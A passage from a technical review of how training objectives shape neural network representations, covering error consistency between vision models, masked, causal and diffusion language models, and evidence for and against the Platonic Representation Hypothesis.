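| ALIGN, from names | 75.5 | 23.0 | 0.37 | 83.4 |

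Combining two ResNet-50s barely improves accuracy, because they fail on mostly the same images. Combining a ResNet-50 with ALIGN improves accuracy by about 7 points, even though ALIGN alone is slightly less accurate than the second ResNet-50, because ALIGN is often right where the first network is wrong.

SimCLR is the best test of the objective's effect because it was trained on the same images as the ResNet-50. Its disagreement was 12.8%, within the 10.3 to 14.7% range for supervised networks with other architectures. So changing the objective altered the errors no more than changing the architecture did, although fine-tuning on labels may have reduced the effect.

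CLIP and ALIGN differ from the ResNet-50 in both data and objective. Three more accurate models, BiT, CLIP-L and ALIGN, help to separate these factors because all three learned from large collections other than ImageNet before an ImageNet classifier was added. BiT, which trained on labelled images, disagreed with the ResNet-50 on 15.9% of images. CLIP-L and ALIGN, which trained by matching images with captions, disagreed with it on 16.4% and 16.8%. Caption matching therefore added little to the disagreement caused by a different training set, though the three models also differ in architecture and size.

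The way a model produces its answers matters too. Giving ALIGN a trained classifier raised its kappa with the ResNet-50 from 0.37 to 0.47.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also found that CLIP-S was better at classifying human-made objects and the ResNet-50 at classifying natural ones. CLIP-S and SimCLR differed in the same way, although both are contrastive. The researchers suspect that CLIP's training images are the main reason.

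### Agreement with human similarity judgements

The objective has a clearer effect in a test that uses the representation directly, without a trained classifier. People see three images of different objects and pick the odd one out. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) describes 4.7 million such choices by 12,340 people, covering 1,854 objects. For a network, the odd one out is the image that isn't in the pair with the highest cosine similarity.

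*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that networks with different architectures but the same objective agreed with people about equally often, while changing the objective had a significant effect. SimCLR and MoCo v2 agreed with people more than Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg did, although those three were more accurate on ImageNet. Across models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people was only 0.10. Qian, Geisler and Wei note in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* that model size made no significant difference either.

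This test detects differences that a linear classifier can undo. With the sitting cat, lying cat and sitting dog from the earlier example, the odd one out would be the dog for Network A, which stores only the class. For Network B with pose tripled, it would be the lying cat, because the other two animals are sitting. A linear classifier can name the animals from either representation, so an objective can change which images a network represents as similar without changing its classification errors.

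### When kappa misleads

Although kappa corrects for chance agreement, it still depends on accuracy. Two classifiers whose accuracies differ by $d$ must disagree on at least a share $d$ of the images. Qian and colleagues show that this limits kappa to

$$\kappa \le \frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}.$$

In *Beyond accuracy*, people named the correct shape in about 78% of the images with conflicting shape and texture, and ResNet-50 in 18%. With an accuracy gap this large ($d = 0.6$), kappa cannot exceed 0.12. The observed value of 0.068 is more than half that maximum, though far below the 0.33 between people. The low value therefore reflects how often the network was wrong more than which images it got wrong.

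This limit also affects the 2021 results for larger models. On the five image sets where people were more accurate than the models, including sketches and silhouettes, a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people. Training on more data may have raised kappa on these sets partly by bringing the models' accuracy closer to people's.

Comparisons between networks are also less reliable because ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 classes, while these tests use only 16 categories. Combining the class probabilities into 16 categories made the networks favour a few of them. In an extreme case, two networks that answered "knife" to every image would have a kappa of 1, whatever they represented. Qian and colleagues attribute the very high kappa between networks on the line drawings to this bias. After they trained a new classifier for the 16 categories, the kappa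 values largely agreed with results from their own measure on other images. The comparison of contrastive and supervised networks used the same drawings, so the bias may have affected it too.

Small samples also make estimates of kappa less certain. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 images. With 160 drawings or silhouettes, it would be roughly 0.3 wide, since the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images and an accuracy of about 75%.

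Klein and colleagues also recalculated the results for the 52 models from 2021. People still agreed more with one another than with any model, but every model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. Small differences between two objectives in error consistency with humans therefore need much more data to be convincing.

### Separating consistency from accuracy

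In 2025, Qian and colleagues proposed decision variable correlation, a measure that does not depend on accuracy or on a preference for certain answers. For two classes, such as cats and dogs, they find the direction $w$ in a network's representation $h(x)$ that best separates them. The value $w \cdot h(x)$ measures how strongly image $x$ is represented as one class rather than the other. They correlate these values between two networks over images of the same class. The correlation is high if the same dogs score as particularly doglike in both networks, even if one network makes more errors.

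They applied it to 43 ImageNet classifiers and to recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques. The correlation was 0.57 between the monkeys and averaged 0.29 between networks and monkeys. Networks from the same architecture family were more alike than networks from different families. Kappa gave similar results when they trained new classifiers on the same data, averaging 0.23 between networks and 0.22 between the monkeys, so the networks were not unusually similar to one another.

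Adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause errors, did have a large effect. Nine networks with different architectures, all fine-tuned this way on ImageNet, had an average correlation of 0.69 with one another but were much less similar to ordinary classifiers. This fits the earlier evidence that augmentation shapes a representation, because adversarial training also teaches a network to ignore certain changes.

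Thirteen models, including CLIP and BiT, that were trained on larger datasets also differed more from ordinary ImageNet classifiers than those classifiers did from one another. Because their training data also changed, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective. These models were no closer to the monkeys, with an average correlation of 0.24. *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappa values of only 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people on newer images designed to challenge models trained on web data.

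For language models, Klein and colleagues point to a 2025 variant of kappa that compares the answers themselves, so two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement. A high score between two leading language models would still be weak evidence about the effect of the objective, because developers train most such models to predict the next token.

### From shared errors to shared representations

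If two networks give different answers to the same image, the difference may come from their classifiers rather than their encoders, as ALIGN's two ways of naming images show. To attribute it to the encoders, researchers have to train and apply the classifiers in the same way.

The reverse inference, from similar errors to similar representations, is weaker, so comparing errors can't replace comparing representations directly. Two networks can give the same answer to every image and still represent the images differently, just as two sorting algorithms can produce the same list by different steps. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with six other networks and found little correlation between CKA, a measure of representational similarity, and error consistency.

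## Language models trained to predict the next word, a hidden word or a whole text

Language models trained with different objectives usually also differ in their attention pattern, which determines which tokens each token can draw on. In a causal language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Otherwise the model could copy the next token instead of predicting it. A masked language model can let every token attend to every other, because its input does not contain the hidden tokens. A difference between the two models' representations may therefore come from the objective, the attention pattern or both.

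A causal model gives "bank" the same vector at every layer in "The bank raised its rates" and "The bank of the river flooded", because the text up to that word is the same. This is true even before training. A masked model can use the rest of each sentence to separate the two meanings.

The objectives also provide different amounts of training signal from the same text. A causal model makes a prediction at every token, while a masked model that hides 15% of the tokens predicts only those.

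Encoder-decoder models such as T5 combine a bidirectional encoder with a left-to-right decoder. The loss applies only to the decoder's predictions, so the encoder is trained only to provide information that improves them. Such an encoder differs from a masked language model in its training objective, but both use bidirectional attention.

### Three objectives on the same sentences

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained separate six-layer transformers to predict the next word, predict masked words, and translate. They used the same English sentences, architecture and initial weights for all three. For translation, they studied only the encoder. They trained their main models on 5.8 million sentence pairs, and the findings also held for other datasets and initialisations.

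They first measured how much a token's vector reveals about the token itself. They collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens, sorted the vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and estimated the mutual information between the token $t$ and its cluster $c$:

$$I(t;c)=\sum_{t,c}p(t,c)\log\frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}.$$

This is 0 if every cluster contains the same mix of tokens, and highest if each cluster contains only one token.

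In the causal model, information about the current token fell steadily with depth. The vector at each position is used to predict the next word, and much of the information that identifies the current word does not help with that prediction. The translation encoder lost much less of this information, presumably because its decoder needs it to translate the word.

In the masked model, information about a word's identity fell in the lower layers but recovered in the top two. Voita and colleagues suggest that the lower layers replace some of this information with information about the word's context, and that the top layers then reconstruct the word because the model has to predict it. BEiT and iGPT, which also have to produce parts of their input, show a similar return to local detail in their last layers.

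A nearest-neighbour test gave much the same curves. It checked whether the vectors closest to an occurrence of a word such as "is" belonged to other occurrences of "is" or to similar words such as "are" and "was". Other tests showed that the causal model's lower layers accumulated information about the grammar of the preceding text. Later layers lost this information as they formed predictions about upcoming words.

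Voita and colleagues compared the three models directly using a variant of canonical correlation analysis on more than 100,000 tokens. The vectors had 512 dimensions, so there were enough tokens to avoid the trivial agreement that such scores can show when there are too few inputs. Changing the objective changed the representations much more than changing the initialisation did. The masked model and the translation encoder were closer to each other than either was to the causal model.

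The masked and translation models may group together because both see the whole sentence, or because both have to represent the current word. The causal model sees only the preceding words and has to predict the next one, so it differs from the other two in both respects, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The masked model and the translation encoder have the same attention pattern, so the differences between them must come from something else in their training.

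Part of that difference comes from the corrupted input used in masked training. Voita and colleagues measured a token's influence by preventing other tokens from attending to it at one layer and recording how much their vectors changed. Rare words had an extreme influence at every layer of the causal model and in the first layer of the translation encoder, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. When the researchers retrained the causal and translation models with 10% of their input tokens replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared. A model trained on corrupted input apparently learns not to rely on a rare word before processing the context.

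### Word identity and context

More recent evidence on words and context comes partly from a diffusion language model. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how two nouns are related, for example whether one is a kind of the other or a part of it. For words $w$ and $v$ with vectors $e_w$ and $e_v$, the probe scores each relation $r$ as $e_w^\top W_r e_v$, where $W_r$ is a learned matrix, and predicts the relation with the highest score.

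They then removed either the word or its context from the vectors and trained new probes. To remove the context, they changed the attention weights so that each word attended only to itself or equally to every token. The word's identity tended to matter more in the causal model, and context in the masked and diffusion models.

The attention pattern could explain this result without any effect of the objective, because the causal model has only the preceding text as context. Cao and colleagues also removed words differently across the models. In the masked and diffusion models, they replaced the word with a mask symbol, which left the text on both sides visible. In the causal model, they used the vector of the preceding token, which reflects only the text to the left of the removed word.

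### An encoder-decoder model among causal ones

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compares three causal models, Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral, with the encoder of FLAN-T5, a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 between pairs of causal models and at most 0.11 between FLAN-T5 and the causal models. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap did not show this grouping, as it was 0.19 to 0.43 among the causal models and 0.10 to 0.40 between them and FLAN-T5.

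A comparison with untrained networks makes the CKA result doubtful. For Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, CKA fell from 0.81 before training to about 0.01 afterwards. The mutual nearest-neighbour score rose, as expected, from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit suspects that a few dimensions with very large values dominate CKA in the trained models. The study also used only 24 pairs of words and concepts. With so few inputs, CKA can be close to 1 by chance, so the high score before training is not evidence of real similarity.

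A second test did separate FLAN-T5 from the others. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to map one model's middle-layer vector for a question to another model's vector for the same question. When tested on 20 new questions, the mapped vector was closest to the correct question's vector 45 to 50% of the time for the three pairs of causal models, but only 5% of the time, the chance rate, from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5. This failure could have several causes, because FLAN-T5 differs from the causal models in its objective, attention pattern, training data and instruction tuning. With 20 questions, the accuracies are also very uncertain.

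### Masked and causal models trained on the same text

Two larger studies from 2025 trained masked and causal models on the same text with the same architecture. They measured performance on tasks, not similarity between representations.

In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, with a standard training run of 100 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned every model, including those trained with causal attention, on 12 datasets using attention in both directions. Using the same attention pattern at this stage removes one difference between the models but puts the causal models at a disadvantage, because they hadn't trained with that pattern before.

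Masked training gave better results on classifying texts and finding answers in a passage. Causal models did well at search, where the gap between the two narrowed as the models grew. At labelling individual words, for example as names of people or places, causal models matched masked ones, and at 610 million parameters they clearly beat them. This last result complicates an explanation that Voita and colleagues proposed in 2019 for the success of masked pretraining. They suggested that the top of a causal model doesn't represent either the current word and those before it or the words that follow well. Fine-tuning can evidently recover enough information about the current word to label it.

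Causal models also learned faster at first, outperforming masked models on classification and question answering for roughly the first quarter of training, and on search for about the first half. One likely reason is that causal models make a prediction at every token, while the masked models in this comparison predicted only 40% of tokens.

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ettin, a suite of masked and causal models in six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. The two models of each size differ only in their objective and attention pattern. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the 400-million-parameter masked model scored 91.3 and the causal model of the same size scored 88.2. The 150-million-parameter masked model also outscored that causal model, with 89.2.

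Causal models did better on average on tests designed for text generation, but their advantage depended on the kind of test. At 400 million parameters, the masked model scored 35.6 on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, while the causal model scored 33.6. The causal models' large leads on tasks such as answering trivia questions outweighed this deficit.

Weller and colleagues also compared the pronouns that masked and causal models chose in sentences about people's occupations. Masked models chose gender-neutral pronouns more often than causal models did, but both favoured male pronouns over female ones. The objective or attention pattern may have caused this difference, but the tests also differed. Masked models filled in a hidden pronoun, while causal models chose the version of the whole sentence to which they gave the highest probability.

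Similar performance is also possible in theory. In *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) study models that learn a task from examples in their input. Given nine examples, a model trained with their version of the masked objective predicts each answer from the other eight examples. A model trained with the causal version uses only the earlier examples, so it predicts the second answer from one example and the ninth from eight. They prove upper limits on the error that shrink at the same rate for both objectives, though these limits may be far above the actual errors.

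### Changing the objective midway

Both 2025 studies also switched the objective during training, and their results seem to conflict. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that a model trained on the causal objective for the first 25% of its steps and the masked objective for the rest reliably beat one trained only on the masked objective. Using the causal objective for 75% of the steps still gave comparable results.

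They also trained finished models further. After 22,000 more steps of masked training, a model first trained with the causal objective was better at classifying texts and labelling words than one trained with the masked objective throughout. The two were about equal on search and question answering.

In the Ettin suite, by contrast, switching objectives did not produce the best model for either kind of task. Weller and colleagues trained finished causal models on masked prediction for another 50 billion tokens. The converted models stayed close to the original causal ones on MNLI. They improved a lot on search, but at 400 million parameters the converted model scored 41.4, below the 42.2 of the model trained with masking from the start.

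Switching from the masked to the causal objective had a similar limit. After conversion, a masked model with 1 billion parameters scored 18.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the model that had been causal throughout scored 32.0. The converted model did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, scoring 37.0 against 27.0.

Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of training. With only 100 billion tokens, a model benefits from learning faster with the causal objective, but this advantage disappears in longer runs. The two studies also differ in how much of the training came after the switch in objective. In the Ettin models, the extra 50 billion tokens were only about 2% of all training, while in the successful models of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the final masked phase was between a quarter and three-quarters. The two sets of results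 are compatible if a short second phase leaves much of the first objective's effect in place.

### Restoring a whole text

Masked diffusion models, like masked language models, attend in both directions. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. LLaDA is a diffusion model trained from scratch, Qwen2.5 is a causal model, and Dream-7B was initialized with Qwen2.5's weights and then trained by diffusion.

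The cosine between a token's vectors at successive layers shows how much each layer changes the vector's direction. In LLaDA, this cosine stayed above 0.95 for the first 13 of 32 layers and fell in the later ones. Qwen2.5 had no such plateau, and its cosines already dropped in some of the first six layers.

A cosine above 0.95 between neighbouring layers doesn't guarantee that the first and thirteenth layers are alike, because small changes can add up. At a cosine of 0.95, a layer can turn a vector by about 18 degrees, which amounts to adding a perpendicular correction almost a third as long as the vector. Ten such turns in the same direction would reverse the vector.

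Skipping layers tests more directly whether a model needs them. Goel and colleagues skipped the layers that changed each model's representation least, but never two in a row. The table shows the resulting accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent. All the models except Dream-7B base had also been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | No layers skipped | 2 skipped | 4 skipped | 6 skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
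| LLaDA | 79 | 75 | 74 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 | 62 | 51 | 26 | 4 |
| Dream-7B, base | 74 | 75 | 50 | 16 |
| Dream-7B, instruction-tuned | 80 | 73 | 14 | 3 |

LLaDA kept 94% of its original score with six layers skipped, while Qwen2.5 kept 42% with four skipped. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, LLaDA kept 83% with six layers skipped and Qwen2.5 kept 3%.

LLaDA's early layers still do some necessary computation. With eight layers skipped, the model kept 94% of its GSM8K score if no two were adjacent, but only 40% if all eight were consecutive. Neighbouring layers may be able to compensate for a skipped layer, but not when they are skipped too.

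Goel and colleagues also compared the vectors of neighbouring tokens within each layer. These were very similar in LLaDA's early layers, while in Qwen2.5 they changed considerably from token to token in every layer. The researchers take this as a sign that diffusion training produces more global representations. Some of the similarity could come from LLaDA's input, in which many neighbouring tokens are the same mask symbol. However, Dream-7B also uses mask symbols, and its vectors changed from token to token much as Qwen2.5's did.

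It is not yet clear that the diffusion objective causes LLaDA's redundancy, because LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, attention pattern and number of layers (32 in LLaDA, 28 in Qwen2.5). LLaDA was the only diffusion model of comparable scale trained from scratch that Goel and colleagues knew of, so its redundancy could be peculiar to that model.

They also cite Skean and colleagues, who found in 2025 that a language model's intermediate layers can hold richer representations than its last layers. This would fit the earlier account of causal and masked models, in which the last layers discard some information as they form a prediction. Comparing models only at the output could therefore exaggerate their differences, as it does in vision.

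### What remains of the original objective

Dream-7B is the clearest case of an earlier objective's effects persisting. It started from Qwen2.5's weights and was then trained with the same diffusion objective and attention pattern as LLaDA, but the similarity between its layers still closely follows that of Qwen2.5. The starting weights therefore influenced the similarity between layers more than the later diffusion training did.

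Diffusion training did not clearly make Dream-7B more tolerant of skipped layers. Goel and colleagues point out that the base version loses accuracy more gradually than Qwen2.5, and suggest that diffusion training partly reorganised the model. But the Qwen2.5 they used was instruction-tuned, so the instruction-tuned Dream-7B is a closer match. With four layers skipped, that version kept only 18% of its GSM8K score, while Qwen2.5 kept 42%.

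Two models could change their representations by the same amount at each layer and still encode different things, so a similar profile doesn't imply similar vectors. Measuring CKA between Dream-7B and Qwen2.5 on the same texts would test whether their vectors are similar, with two causal models trained from different initialisations as a baseline.

The choice of vector can also change which model scores higher. *DiffRetriever* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaDA and Dream-7B, neither of them trained for search, on finding passages that answer a question. Each model's score was the average of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten. When the researchers represented each text by the average of all its token vectors, Dream-7B scored 0.034 and LLaDA 0.014. When they instead asked each model for one word to represent the text and used the vector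 at the masked position where that word would go, Dream-7B scored 0.086 and LLaDA 0.158.

Developers can also preserve the causal representation deliberately. Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, converted causal Qwen3 models into diffusion models while keeping a frozen copy of the original as a teacher. The student reads a damaged text $\tilde{x}$ in both directions, while the teacher reads the clean text $x$ from left to right. Apart from a further term that they used in every run, the loss is

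$$L=L_{\text{denoise}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-\cos\big(h_{\text{student}}^{(\ell)}(\tilde{x})_i,\,h_{\text{teacher}}^{(\ell)}(x)_i\big)\big],$$

where the average covers all layers $\ell$ and positions $i$. The second term rewards the student for having the same vectors as the original causal model.

Peng and colleagues trained the models on a code-focused dataset and tested them on HumanEval, counting a problem as solved if any of ten attempts was correct. After 200,000 steps, adding the alignment term raised the score from 24.9% to 31.0% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and from 31.1% to 40.5% for the one with 1.7 billion. The comparison models also started from Qwen3's weights, so the gain comes from preserving Qwen3's representation during training. They could also freeze the embeddings and the feed-forward parts of each layer without lowering quality.

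The gain is surprising in one respect, because the alignment term discourages the student from using the words that follow "bank", which the teacher's vector for "bank" cannot reflect. But the term also gives the student useful guidance when a word is hidden. The teacher still receives that word as input, so the student can match the teacher's vector only by inferring something about the missing word.

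Peng and colleagues conclude that linguistic representations are universal regardless of the order in which a model generates text. Their results support the narrower claim that a representation learned by predicting the next word also works well for restoring hidden words. The alignment term in the loss produces the similarity, as it does in image generators aligned to DINOv2. To show that diffusion training alone leads to the same representation, researchers would have to train a diffusion model from scratch on the causal model's data, without the alignment term, and compare the two models' representations.

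## Whether better models converge whatever their objective

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data, converge on one representation as they improve. This would happen even without a loss term that directly rewards similarity. If so, the training objective should have less effect on what better models represent.

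The hypothesis combines several claims that can be true or false separately:

- More capable models have more similar representations.
- This holds across training objectives, and between models of images and models of text.
- The shared endpoint is a statistical model of the world that produced the images and the text.

"Similar" can also mean that two models' representations match in all distances between inputs, in which inputs are neighbours, or only in broad categories. Much of the dispute in 2026 is about which of these kinds of similarity the evidence supports.

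### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training data. They grouped the models by their performance on a benchmark of varied visual tasks, then used mutual nearest neighbours to measure how similarly the models in each group represented photographs of places. The models that performed best were the most alike. The comparison does not hold data or architecture fixed, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that strong models may be alike partly because their developers make similar choices.

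They also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. Language models that predicted text better had more overlap with vision models. CLIP had the most overlap with the language models, but fine-tuning it on ImageNet classes reduced the overlap.

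The overlap reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement hidden by noise or weak agreement with large differences that remain unexplained.

### Why capable models might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. One is task generality, meaning that fewer representations are good at many tasks than at a few. In the earlier example, a network can tell cats from dogs whether or not it stores pose, but it has to store pose if it must also name the pose. Huh and colleagues do not expect specialised systems to converge.

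Capacity is another possible reason for convergence, since larger networks are more likely to reach a best representation if one exists. Huh and colleagues extend this argument to different objectives only where those objectives have similar minimisers, and that condition is crucial. In the four-image graph, a two-dimensional network can keep class or pose, depending on the choice of positive pairs. Larger networks trained on these different choices would come closer to the two solutions, and so become less alike.

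The remaining cause is a bias towards simple solutions, which may be stronger in larger networks. This bias would stop them from using their extra capacity to solve the same tasks in different, complicated ways.

Huh and colleagues also describe a possible endpoint. Suppose the world is a sequence of discrete events, and each event corresponds to exactly one image and one sentence. For a contrastive model trained to recognise observations that occur close together in time, the best inner products are those of the InfoNCE solution described earlier:

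$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + \text{const}.$$

The pointwise mutual information of $a$ and $b$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that they occur together and the product of their individual probabilities. If two observations each have probability 0.05 and occur together with probability 0.01, the ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is 1.39. These probabilities are the same for images and sentences, so a vision model and a language model would have the same inner products.

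Real images and sentences do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to show in a picture. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) raise further doubts in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. A representation with a few thousand dimensions can satisfy the equation for billions of items only if the table of mutual information has a very simple structure, and they know of no evidence that it does. CLIP and SigLIP also learn their temperature, which changes the best solution. It is unclear whether the equation is relevant to other objectives, such as next-word prediction. At most, then, the argument supports convergence between kinds of data when models are trained with contrastive objectives.

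### Similarity among 64 vision models

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025), Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues tested whether similarity between models depends on the images used to measure it. They computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs among 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets. For each pair of datasets, they then correlated the two sets of scores.

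A high correlation means that model pairs that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on the other. It does not mean that the models are alike, since the correlation would still be 1 if every CKA score were half as high on the second dataset. The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so similarity on one dataset is a useful but imperfect guide to similarity on another.

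The training objective mattered more for these results than architecture or model size. Image-text models were the most similar to one another. Self-supervised models were less similar to one another, but their similarities to each other and to other models were the most stable across datasets. Supervised models had the least stable similarities, especially with image-text models.

Ciernik and colleagues suggest that captions and class labels teach categories that do not transfer to datasets without them. They also mention that self-supervised training tasks vary widely. This variety could raise the correlation by itself, because large differences in similarity are easier to reproduce.

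Some of the effect attributed to the objective may come from the data. Only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, no image-text model was trained on ImageNet, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k was supervised. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge this overlap between objective and dataset.

Their most direct test of the hypothesis compares the CKA of each pair of models with the difference in their accuracy. On ImageNet the relationship was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, accurate models always had similar representations. This difference may be because ImageNet photographs contain many contextual cues, so models can succeed with different strategies, while distinguishing closely related flowers requires particular features. On specialised datasets, such as medical images, similarity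 was again a poor predictor of differences in accuracy.

These results are evidence against the general claim that capable models are alike, but they support the claim for certain kinds of images. Even then, there are exceptions. In the comparison of eight encoders on images of hands, also a single domain, the similarity between two encoders was almost unrelated to the gap in their performance.

### What survives calibration

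*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can appear more similar for reasons unrelated to what they learn. They are usually wider, which raises the CKA score expected by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers often report the highest score over all pairs of layers, which rises by chance as the number of pairs grows.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions and recompute the highest score each time. This gives a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated representations would exceed only about 5% of the time. If the original score is $T$, the calibrated score is

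$$\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia images. It reduced the correlation between CKA and language model capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since two representations with the same geometry also have the same neighbours.

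Calibrating similarity scores by shuffling does not remove the effect of a shared architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and infers that learning makes models less alike. CKA alone is weak evidence for this, since CKA and neighbour overlap moved in opposite directions for Qwen2 and FLAN-T5.

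*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between CKA and nearest neighbours mixes two differences. CKA covers the whole set of inputs and depends on the size of their similarities, while nearest neighbours are local and depend only on which inputs are close. To separate these differences, the paper joins all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length that connects them all. It then measures the share of links that two representations' trees have in common.

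On the same 204 pairs, this overlap also generally increased with model size after calibration, and its rank correlation with mutual nearest neighbours was 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. However, at least half of the tree's links are local, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour.

They then required shared links to have similar lengths. If a link has length $d_X$ in one representation and $d_Y$ in the other, after rescaling each representation, its weight is

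$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X - \log d_Y|}{t}\right).$$

With $t = 0.1$, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39. Stricter settings necessarily lower the scores, but they also flattened the increase with model size, both for the tree and for nearest neighbours. This supports the view that models converge on which inputs are related, but not on the exact distances between them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank these criteria by strictness. The Platonic hypothesis is that models agree by the strictest criterion, but the evidence for it comes from the overlap between neighbours, which is one of the weaker criteria.

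### Coarse agreement between images and text

Even the overlap between neighbours may reflect only broad categories. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and even these may not be very similar to the query image. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the same 1,024 query images and captions but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. There, a vision model may match a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same car model.

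The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in DINOv2 and those in the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million items. The largest collection also came from a different source, but the overlap had already fallen sharply with 1 million Wikipedia images. The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the closest 1% as neighbours instead of the closest ten.

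Better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 when the comparison used ten neighbours among 1 million images, but the trend returned when it used the closest 1%. Gröger and colleagues also used neighbourhoods of about 1% of their collection, so their result supports convergence in coarse structure rather than in fine detail.

Pairs of vision models, including DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, kept much more of their agreement in the larger collections, even though those two have different objectives. The collapse therefore weakens the claim that images and text lead to the same detailed representation, but not the claim that different objectives can lead to the same detailed representation within vision.

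Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the original trend. When they measured capability with four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by text prediction or commonsense completion. Whether better language models converge more with vision models may therefore depend on how capability is measured.

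Short captions omit much of what an image shows, which could explain the remaining gap. Koepke and colleagues tested this by generating captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. It reached 83 to 92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58% when measured by RSA, which compared the full ordering of similarities.

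The paper concludes that the two kinds of model share coarse structure but organise fine structure differently. But in its own results, agreement on the ordering within single ImageNet classes reached 77 to 85% of the level between vision models, so fine distinctions within a class cannot account for the whole gap.

### Shared attributes with different weights

Two models could disagree about neighbours and still represent the same attributes. Bangachev and colleagues propose that a model's representation of an input $x$ has the form

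$$f(x) = A\,(z(x)\odot m(x)) + \text{noise}.$$

The vector $z(x)$ lists which attributes apply to the input, such as "dog" or "outdoors", and is the same for every model. The weights $m(x)$ and the directions in $A$ depend on the architecture and training, including the objective. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. Network B in the earlier example and its variant with pose tripled have the same attributes but different weights. In the variant, the sitting cat's nearest neighbour is the sitting dog.

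Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 30 representations from vision, language and image-text models. Nearest neighbours usually overlapped more for the sparse features than for the original vectors, especially between images and text. The most relevant case for training objectives is MAE, whose original vectors agreed unusually little with those of other models, both here and in the results of Huh and colleagues. Using the sparse features largely removed this difference.

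This supports the idea that models converge on a set of attributes, although the weights they give those attributes still depend on the objective. However, the increase in agreement may come partly from the processing. Bangachev and colleagues removed features that were active on more than 10% of inputs, and simply subtracting each model's average vector also raised agreement. They used samples of 1,000 inputs and ten neighbours, so the improvement may again be limited to coarse structure.

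### Shared data and shared tasks

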